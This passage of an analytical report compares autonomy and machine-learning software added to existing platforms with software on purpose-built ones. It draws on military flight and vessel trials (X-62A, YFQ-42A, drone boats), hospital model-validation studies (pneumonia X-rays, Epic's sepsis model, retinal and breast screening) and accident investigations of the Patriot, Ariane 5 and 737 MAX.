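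With several converted F-16s, engineers could test whether small differences between nominally identical aircraft affect an agent's decisions. They could run the same agent on each jet, give it the same situations and count how often its decisions differed, much as Cidon and colleagues did with five phones. The X-62A cannot be used for this test because it is one of a kind.

### The Gripen E and a former Navy support vessel

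The 2025 flights of Helsing's Centaur on a Gripen E added a second fighter design to the trials, but few measurements from them have been published. Mobility Engineering's summary, which draws on a press release from Saab and Helsing, gives neither a score nor the conditions. The Gripen E first flew in 2017, so a converted aircraft need not be old. If an agent did well on it, the result would be better evidence about adding software to a modern aircraft than about the problems of forty-year-old electronics.

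In 2026 the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and Anduril converted a 368-ton offshore support vessel that the US Navy used to operate, installing VAOne, HD Hyundai's navigation platform, and connecting it to Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and controlling missions. They then ran the vessel for about three and a half hours near Long Beach, California, while shore stations monitored it. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that representatives of the US and South Korean navies and the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, took part.

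This demonstration was more varied than the X-62A intercepts, judging by the published accounts of those flights. The companies changed the vessel's mission, coordinated it with other vessels and showed how it responded to system failures. They reported success in general terms, without giving error rates, response times or details of the sea and weather. A ship that recovers well from a failure its developers prepared for can still perform badly when fog or spray changes its camera images.

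The demonstration's length also limits what it can show. If serious failures occur at a constant average rate r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). By the same 95 per cent standard, a 3.5-hour run without an unplanned failure rules out only rates above about 0.86 per hour, or one failure every 70 minutes. To support a rate below one per thousand hours, roughly the aviation standard for low-risk systems that Lohn cites, a vessel would need about 3,000 hours without such a failure.

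HD Hyundai and Anduril are also building a new vessel together in Ulsan, South Korea. When The Maritime Executive reported on the demonstration, the companies expected to begin sea trials off the United States as early as the following month. If they run the same navigation and mission software on both ships, they could compare a converted vessel with a new one, though they would have to allow for differences in size, engines and sensors.

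### What the government interface standardises

The Air Force put outside suppliers' software into the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A through an open architecture that Air Force Times identifies as the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A software company writes its program to exchange data through A-GRA, and the manufacturer makes the aircraft's flight control and mission systems work with the same interface.

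General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A, reports a test in which the aircraft's crew on the ground switched on Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. An operator then sent commands to the jet, which carried them out for more than four hours. The company's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure. The test checked whether commands passed correctly from the operator through Sidekick to the aircraft. It did not show whether Sidekick would choose well in an unfamiliar situation, because a person chose the tasks.

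Four hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.75 per hour, by the calculation used for the ship. The two runs are therefore almost equally weak evidence of long-term reliability, and they cannot show whether the new jet is more or less reliable than the converted ship.

A common interface also does not remove all distribution shift. Two aircraft might both report a contact at 40 kilometres in the same format, although the first aircraft's radar is accurate to 50 metres and the second's to 200. An agent trained on the first aircraft could read the second aircraft's messages but overestimate their accuracy. A-GRA makes the agent easier to install, but developers still have to check separately whether the new data resemble the training data.

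When the Air Force announced the integration, Sidekick was on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's software was on the YFQ-44A, so any difference in performance could have come from the aircraft or the software. The Air Force could separate these effects by flying both programs on both aircraft, which A-GRA should allow. But both aircraft are new, so this test would not compare a new aircraft with a converted one.

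The weapons tests later in 2026 also examined the connections between operator, aircraft and weapon more than the software's decision-making. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay* (Rogoway, 2026) reported on 30 November that the jet had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time. The jet fired at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). Before the launch, testers had flown it with inert missiles to check its handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it executed operators' commands precisely. The YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 nearly six months earlier.

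The converted X-62A faced a harder sensing problem in April than the purpose-built YFQ-42A did in its missile test, because it had to follow a real aircraft with a live sensor. The tests differed because the teams wanted to learn different things. A first launch from a weapons bay has to show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, and a real target would add risk without helping to show this.

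The Air Force has ordered both drones into production. It also planned to bring them to Emerald Flag, a large exercise. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes this as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. A large exercise can produce combinations of aircraft, radio traffic and timing that a single test flight does not. To learn about brittleness, the organisers would have to record which of those combinations were absent from the software's training and how performance changed when they occurred.

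### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and announced on 21 May that YFQ-42A flight tests had resumed.

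An autopilot needs the weight to work out how much lift the aircraft requires. It needs the centre of gravity to predict how strongly each movement of the control surfaces will raise or lower the nose. Both change as the aircraft burns fuel or carries different loads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 5,000-kilogram jet has its centre of gravity 10 centimetres further back than the autopilot assumes. The error in the turning effect on the nose is the weight times that distance:

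5,000 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 4,900 newton-metres

A 100-kilogram load hanging five metres from the centre of gravity would have the same effect. An autopilot might have time to correct the resulting movement at high altitude, but just after take-off the aircraft is close to the ground and its low speed makes its control surfaces less effective.

General Atomics president David Alexander told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new, high-performance autopilot developed for the YFQ-42A prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the Air Force and General Atomics carried out the safety review. The manufacturer therefore helped investigate its own aircraft, although the Air Force also had reason to find the cause before it flew the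 type again.

The published finding does not show that the autopilot used a learned model or that unfamiliar data caused its error. Conventional control code can also miscalculate weight and balance. Even so, OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. The entry is dated the day of the crash, weeks before General Atomics announced the cause, and its text is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who uses such databases to count AI accidents may mistake a conventional software fault for a machine learning failure.

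The crash shows one risk of designing a vehicle from the start. Engineers had to write a new autopilot for a new airframe, and the autopilot did not match the airframe. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, dates the type's first flight to August 2025, so they had about eight months of flying to find the mistake. The VENOM team avoided that task by keeping the F-16's existing flight software. One accident is not enough to establish which approach is safer, and the converted F-16s also have new parts that could fail, including the auto-throttle and interface.

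Comparing crash counts would be misleading. If an agent makes a dangerous error in a VENOM F-16, the pilot can switch it off and land, and the flight may never appear in a public accident record. The same kind of error in a drone can destroy the aircraft. A fair comparison would count the pilot's interventions in the converted jet alongside the drone's crashes and remote interventions, and would account for the flying hours of both.

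### The drone-boat accidents

Purpose-built vessels also had problems in US Navy tests off California in 2025. In July, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The American companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

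In a Reuters report carried by TRT World, an anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of human error and software failures, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat companies declined to comment, and no official finding has confirmed this explanation.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software. The suspension does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident. The company told Reuters it stood behind the product's safety and capability.

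An interface between a boat and outside software has to specify which of them has control at each moment and what happens when messages stop. If the software is designed for a boat that stops after losing contact, but the boat keeps its last speed setting, a collision can occur even though both follow their own instructions. This example is hypothetical, since the Reuters account does not give the sequence of messages. On a VENOM F-16, control can be settled more simply with the pilot's switch, but only because someone is on board to use it.

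The boats did not inherit electronics from an older crewed vessel, so old equipment cannot explain the trouble. Their arrangement is similar to that of the new combat drones, where one company supplies the vehicle and another may supply the autonomy software. A published interface leaves engineers with fewer connections to design, but they still have to test how the vehicle and the software behave when something goes wrong.

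No one has publicly linked the YFQ-42A crash or either boat accident to a learned model failing under distribution shift, so the accidents are not evidence that purpose-built systems are brittle in the way Maven's models were in snow. They do weaken the argument that designing a vehicle for autonomy from the start removes integration problems. The autopilot did not match the jet's physical properties, and, if the Reuters source is right, the boats and their outside software failed to communicate properly.

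### No like-for-like comparison

No armed force or company has published a trial of a converted and a purpose-built vehicle performing the same task with the same software under the same conditions. The X-62A followed a live aircraft, the YFQ-42A carried out an operator's commands, and the converted ship handled changes of mission. Any difference between their results would reflect the task at least as much as the vehicle.

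DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* describes a plan to develop autonomy software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. This may come closest to a comparison of converted and purpose-built aircraft, but the order of the tests would favour the converted F-16. If the software performed worse on the uncrewed aircraft, the cause might be that its developers had prepared it for the F-16.

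To correct for this, researchers could develop one agent for each aircraft, with equal resources, and fly both agents on both. They would also have to test each agent on its own aircraft in familiar conditions and in conditions absent from its training, such as heavy jamming. Let e be the failure rate. The extra loss on the converted aircraft is then

(e_converted, unfamiliar − e_converted, familiar) − (e_new, unfamiliar − e_new, familiar)

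A positive result would mean that the converted aircraft lost more performance when conditions changed, even if it had started out better.

Such an experiment would have to be far larger than any of these trials. Suppose one aircraft fails in 5 per cent of intercepts and the other in 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 430 independent intercepts with each aircraft, about 16 times as many as the X-62A made in April. That is for a single condition, and comparing how much each aircraft's performance drops between conditions would take more. Simulations could provide enough intercepts cheaply, but only flights can show whether the simulated sensors match the real ones.

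## Hospital studies: prediction models added to existing records and scanners

Hospitals add machine learning to record systems designed for notes and billing, and to scanners designed to produce images for people to read. Independent researchers can test the models on patient records and publish the results, even when those results contradict the supplier's claims. Later diagnoses often show which patients were ill, so researchers can check a model's predictions against what happened, which armed forces can rarely do.

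Most of the studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC measures only the ranking, it doesn't show whether a hospital has set a sensible alert threshold.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

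Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image classifier to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained versions on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then measured the AUC of each on images it had not seen:

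| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Moving a model between NIH and Mount Sinai lowered its AUC by 0.055 in one direction and 0.085 in the other. The smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

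The version trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test set but no more than 0.805 on either part alone. It could score higher on the mixture because the source of an image was itself a clue. About 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1 per cent of NIH's. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any lungs, has an AUC of

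½(1 + s − t)

Here s is the share of the pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai, and t is the share of the other images that did. The published results imply that s was about 0.92 and t about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried such a rule.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of each image, but could also identify the source without them. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. The researchers suspect that the network was detecting subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images.

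To test whether the pneumonia classifier relied on such differences, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. When 5 per cent of patients at each source had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested only on the two sources would have chosen the version that did worse in Indiana.

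The same risk exists inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from a ward or the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one department's images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The hypothetical infrared cameras described earlier posed the same problem.

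Patients, scanners and labels all differed between the hospitals, so the falls in performance do not measure the effect of equipment alone. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted a case as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The experiment with engineered training sets shows that the classifier used an image's source when it helped, but not how much of the original fall in performance this caused.

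### Epic's sepsis model and the developer's figures

Epic Systems sells a widely used electronic record system. In 2018 it released a model that runs inside that system and predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic was therefore retrofitting its own product, and it did not lack data. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the model.

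*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents and other data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

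*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred, or 67 per cent. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only about 12 per cent of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with the condition. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an early warning could help most.

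Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for detecting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and removed scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition.

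The fall in AUC is therefore a poor measure of the effect of moving a model to different patients. The host record system did contribute, because it readily supplies bills and the times of orders but not when a patient became ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other independent tests of the model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

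Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, which Epic trains on each site's own records with a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did better at every site, and its AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

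The improvement did not require a new record system, which is good evidence that developers can repair a poor retrofit on the same host. Epic changed the model type, the definition and the training data together, so the study cannot show which change helped most.

The four health systems still differed considerably:

| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Patients flagged who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
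|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Wong and colleagues attribute part of the difference in AUC to the mix of patients. The Michigan and Oregon data came from specialist teaching hospitals, whose patients have more complex conditions and more often develop sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict.

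The last column also depends on the hosts. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. The number excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, and the AUC does not account for these missed cases. At Michigan, 69.9 per cent of sepsis cases remained, so catching 60 per cent of those means catching only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.699). At Emory the figure is about 54 per cent.

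Each hospital's choice of alert threshold also mattered. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have flagged fewer than 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could score. Even with suitable thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The researchers note that their results may overstate the new model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, both of which count towards the definition of sepsis. The overall sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

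Many hospitals have been slow to adopt the improved version. In August 2025, nearly three years after its release, 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 still had the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses in Thailand had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to learn how conditions there affected the model's use.

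The model accepts only images above a set quality. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, sometimes when the nurse had seen no sign of disease.

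The model ran on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload every picture over its internet connection. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

These losses came mostly from conditions in the host clinics. Better lighting and a faster connection would have helped the same patients, but nobody photographed them again in better conditions to measure how much. Laboratory accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the technology only on gradable images, 25,326 of them from Thailand's screening programme. If a clinic's system rejects 20 per cent of pictures and is right about 95 per cent of the rest, it gives a correct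 answer for only 76 per cent of all pictures.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, found that accuracy held up in live use. The system screened 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. In the clinics, the system's failures to give an answer were therefore a bigger problem than its wrong answers. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, but that figure does not measure accuracy.

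A military program that rejected low-quality images instead of guessing what they show would be less useful in dust or poor light, but it would mislead fewer operators.

### Changing the scanner

Recent breast-screening research shows that a newer machine can cause problems for a model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on mammograms of 115,973 women screened by Britain's National Health Service in 2015 and 2016. They counted cancers that doctors found at the time or in the following 39 months. The model detected 54 per cent of these cancers and the first human reader detected 44 per cent.

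The model would have recalled 6.3 per cent of women screened on an older Hologic machine for further tests, and 10.9 per cent of those screened on a newer one. The machines screened different women, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the equipment. If the scanner did cause the difference, the problem was unfamiliar images rather than an old machine.

In 2023 the researchers ran the model at 12 sites in London without letting it affect decisions. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. At the two screening services that ran the sites, the model flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. When the researchers scored both periods in the same way, the model's AUC was 0.98 on both the 2023 images and the earlier ones.

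Both results can be true because AUC depends only on ranking. If every woman's score rises by the same amount, their order stays the same but more scores pass a fixed threshold. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 per cent. They did not have to retrain the model. The human readers' results had also changed since 2016, so a change in the women attending probably accounted for some of the shift.

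*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* also found that thresholds depend on equipment. It tested one model on images from three types of machine. Using a separate threshold for each type reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. The model still sent at least twice as many cases to a panel of doctors as the existing screening programme did, and it performed worse overall than two human readers and a panel.

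*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* most clearly separates the effects of the scanner from those of the patient. Researchers repeatedly scanned a phantom, a physical model of a patient, with aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in three brain arteries. Between scans they changed only the radiation dose and the method of turning measurements into an image. A commercial model's results were consistent at medium doses but inconsistent at low doses and, with one of the two methods, at high doses as well. Specialists could see all three aneurysms at any dose above 2 milligrays, while the model's results became unreliable below 7 or 8 milligrays.

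Since the phantom never changed, the inconsistency must have come from the scanner's settings or the model's response to them. But the model found the aneurysm in one artery in only 2.4 per cent of scans, and the other two in 75 and 93 per cent. The scanner may not explain every miss, since the researchers suggest that the model's training data may have included few aneurysms of that type.

Other hospitals have added AI to screening without any visible harm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed, and they may have corrected some of its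 errors. The study supports adding AI to an existing screening service with human readers, but it does not measure how well the model alone performs on unfamiliar images.

### Changing the software, and the passage of time

A model can also stop working because it no longer receives images. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own image-analysis programs into use, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe two whose weekly runs fell to zero. One maps nerve pathways in brain scans. It stopped running after staff changed the text description attached to a type of scan, because the software that sends images to the right program no longer recognised it. The other outlined the prostate for radiation treatment, and it stopped receiving images when the hospital's computer architecture changed.

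Neither case involved a change in patients or a loss of accuracy. Staff noticed both failures by tracking how often each program ran. They restored the brain program by changing the routing rules and retired the prostate program because the hospital already had an alternative. Mayo had built both programs itself, and its access to the models did not prevent the failures but probably made them easier to trace.

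Older software can also limit what a working model does. During Kelly and colleagues' trial, Britain's national breast-screening software could not automatically record the AI's results and required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply. That software and national guidelines would both have to change before the model could replace a human reader.

A model's performance can vary even within one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a set that continued until January 2022. The two periods overlapped by almost a year, so time may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also divided the original data 200 different ways to see how much the result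 depended on the choice of training patients.

### What applies to military use

A model can learn the marks a sensor leaves on its images, whether they show lungs or vehicles. A change of camera can make a threshold unsuitable, and renaming a message on an aircraft's data bus can cut off a model, as a renamed message did at the Mayo Clinic. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that accuracy depends on both the model and the institution. A military model's accuracy likewise depends on its host platform.

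Epic's first model probably has a military counterpart too. A detector trained on vehicles that analysts reported learns to find what analysts already find. If the developer also tests it against those reports, its score will look good even if the analysts missed most of the camouflaged vehicles.

But the hospital error rates cannot predict military ones. Technicians position patients for an X-ray, while vehicles appear at many angles and distances. An enemy might also use paint or decoys to defeat a particular model, whereas diseases do not change their appearance for that purpose. Military developers often have nothing like the British study's 39 months of follow-up, because nobody returns to check whether a faint shape was a tank.

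This also makes thresholds harder to correct. Kelly and colleagues had a target recall rate and human readers for comparison, so they could recognise an excessive rate without waiting for diagnoses. Even so, the mix of women varied so much from week to week that changes in accuracy were hard to detect. On a battlefield, alerts might double because the background is unfamiliar to the model or because more enemy vehicles have arrived.

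The hospital studies strongly support the claim that learned models can lose accuracy when conditions change, and the phantom study shows that equipment alone can make their answers inconsistent. They do not show that older equipment exposes models to more change. Some evidence, especially from Britain's screening software, suggests that existing host systems make repair harder, but Epic's second version performed much better on the same record system. No study here compared a retrofitted model with a hospital system designed around machine learning, so the claim that purpose-built systems do better remains untested in this field.

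## Accident investigations and crash records in air defence, spaceflight, aviation and road transport

Accident investigators can examine a failed system's wreckage, source code and recordings, so their reports often show exactly which assumption failed. Some of the best-documented cases, including the software failures in the Patriot missile system, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX, involved conventional software without machine learning. They are still relevant to retrofitting because engineers used old designs in new conditions or added new functions to old machines.

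### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by Congress's auditors, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery ran.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf it faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour, and crews mostly kept it in one place. The Dhahran battery had run continuously for more than 100 hours.

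After the Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and processes only the returns from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time since the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as

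0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

This is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the converted time was therefore behind the true time by

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

Skeel, a computer scientist, points out that this rounding alone would not have caused the failure. The prediction uses the interval between two detections, and because both times are slightly low, subtracting one from the other almost cancels the error. But when programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which added the full 0.343 seconds to the interval.

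A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second) covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The conclusion is the same with either figure, because Patriot officials said the system loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by half, which takes about 20 hours, and this battery had run five times as long. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour, the same mismatch would have shifted the gate by only about nine metres if the system had run for four hours.

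On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous operation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

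According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The tape carrying it was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents cited in the Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Both dates could be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran from elsewhere in the country.

The older platform did make the fault harder to notice. The Patriot had no internal data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. The Army learned of the problem because Israeli commanders did use them. Repair was less of an obstacle. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, although each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two. Wartime transport and a vague warning caused the critical delay.

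The partial upgrade also fits Sculley and colleagues' warning that correcting an error can do harm when other parts of a system depend on it. A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, however, because Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 was the reverse of a retrofit, a new vehicle with a guidance unit almost identical to the one on its predecessor, Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), reconstructed the chain of events from recorded flight data, the source code and the recovered units.

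The guidance unit measured the rocket's movement and orientation. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

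During those 40 seconds the function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained horizontal speed fast enough for the value to exceed that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the value became too large to convert. The software treated this as a hardware fault and shut down the unit's processor.

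The backup unit ran the same software on the same data and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke apart.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of conversion error. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three in range, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

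Testing missed the error because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. In the full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models. Lions and colleagues concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Later simulations with the real trajectory reproduced it.

Ariane 5's two inertial reference units failed together, just as fog degrades every camera at once, so a second copy of a model would offer little protection against distribution shift. The age of the host platform does not explain these failures, since Ariane 5 was on its first flight and the YFQ-42A, whose new autopilot misjudged the aircraft's weight and balance, was also a new vehicle.

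### A new function on the Boeing 737

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward. In some conditions, these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

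The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one at a time. In October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesian investigators. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people.

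Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and follow an existing procedure to stop it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) observed in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews faced several warnings at once, and their cockpits lacked the central alerting system that ranks faults by urgency on most later airliners.

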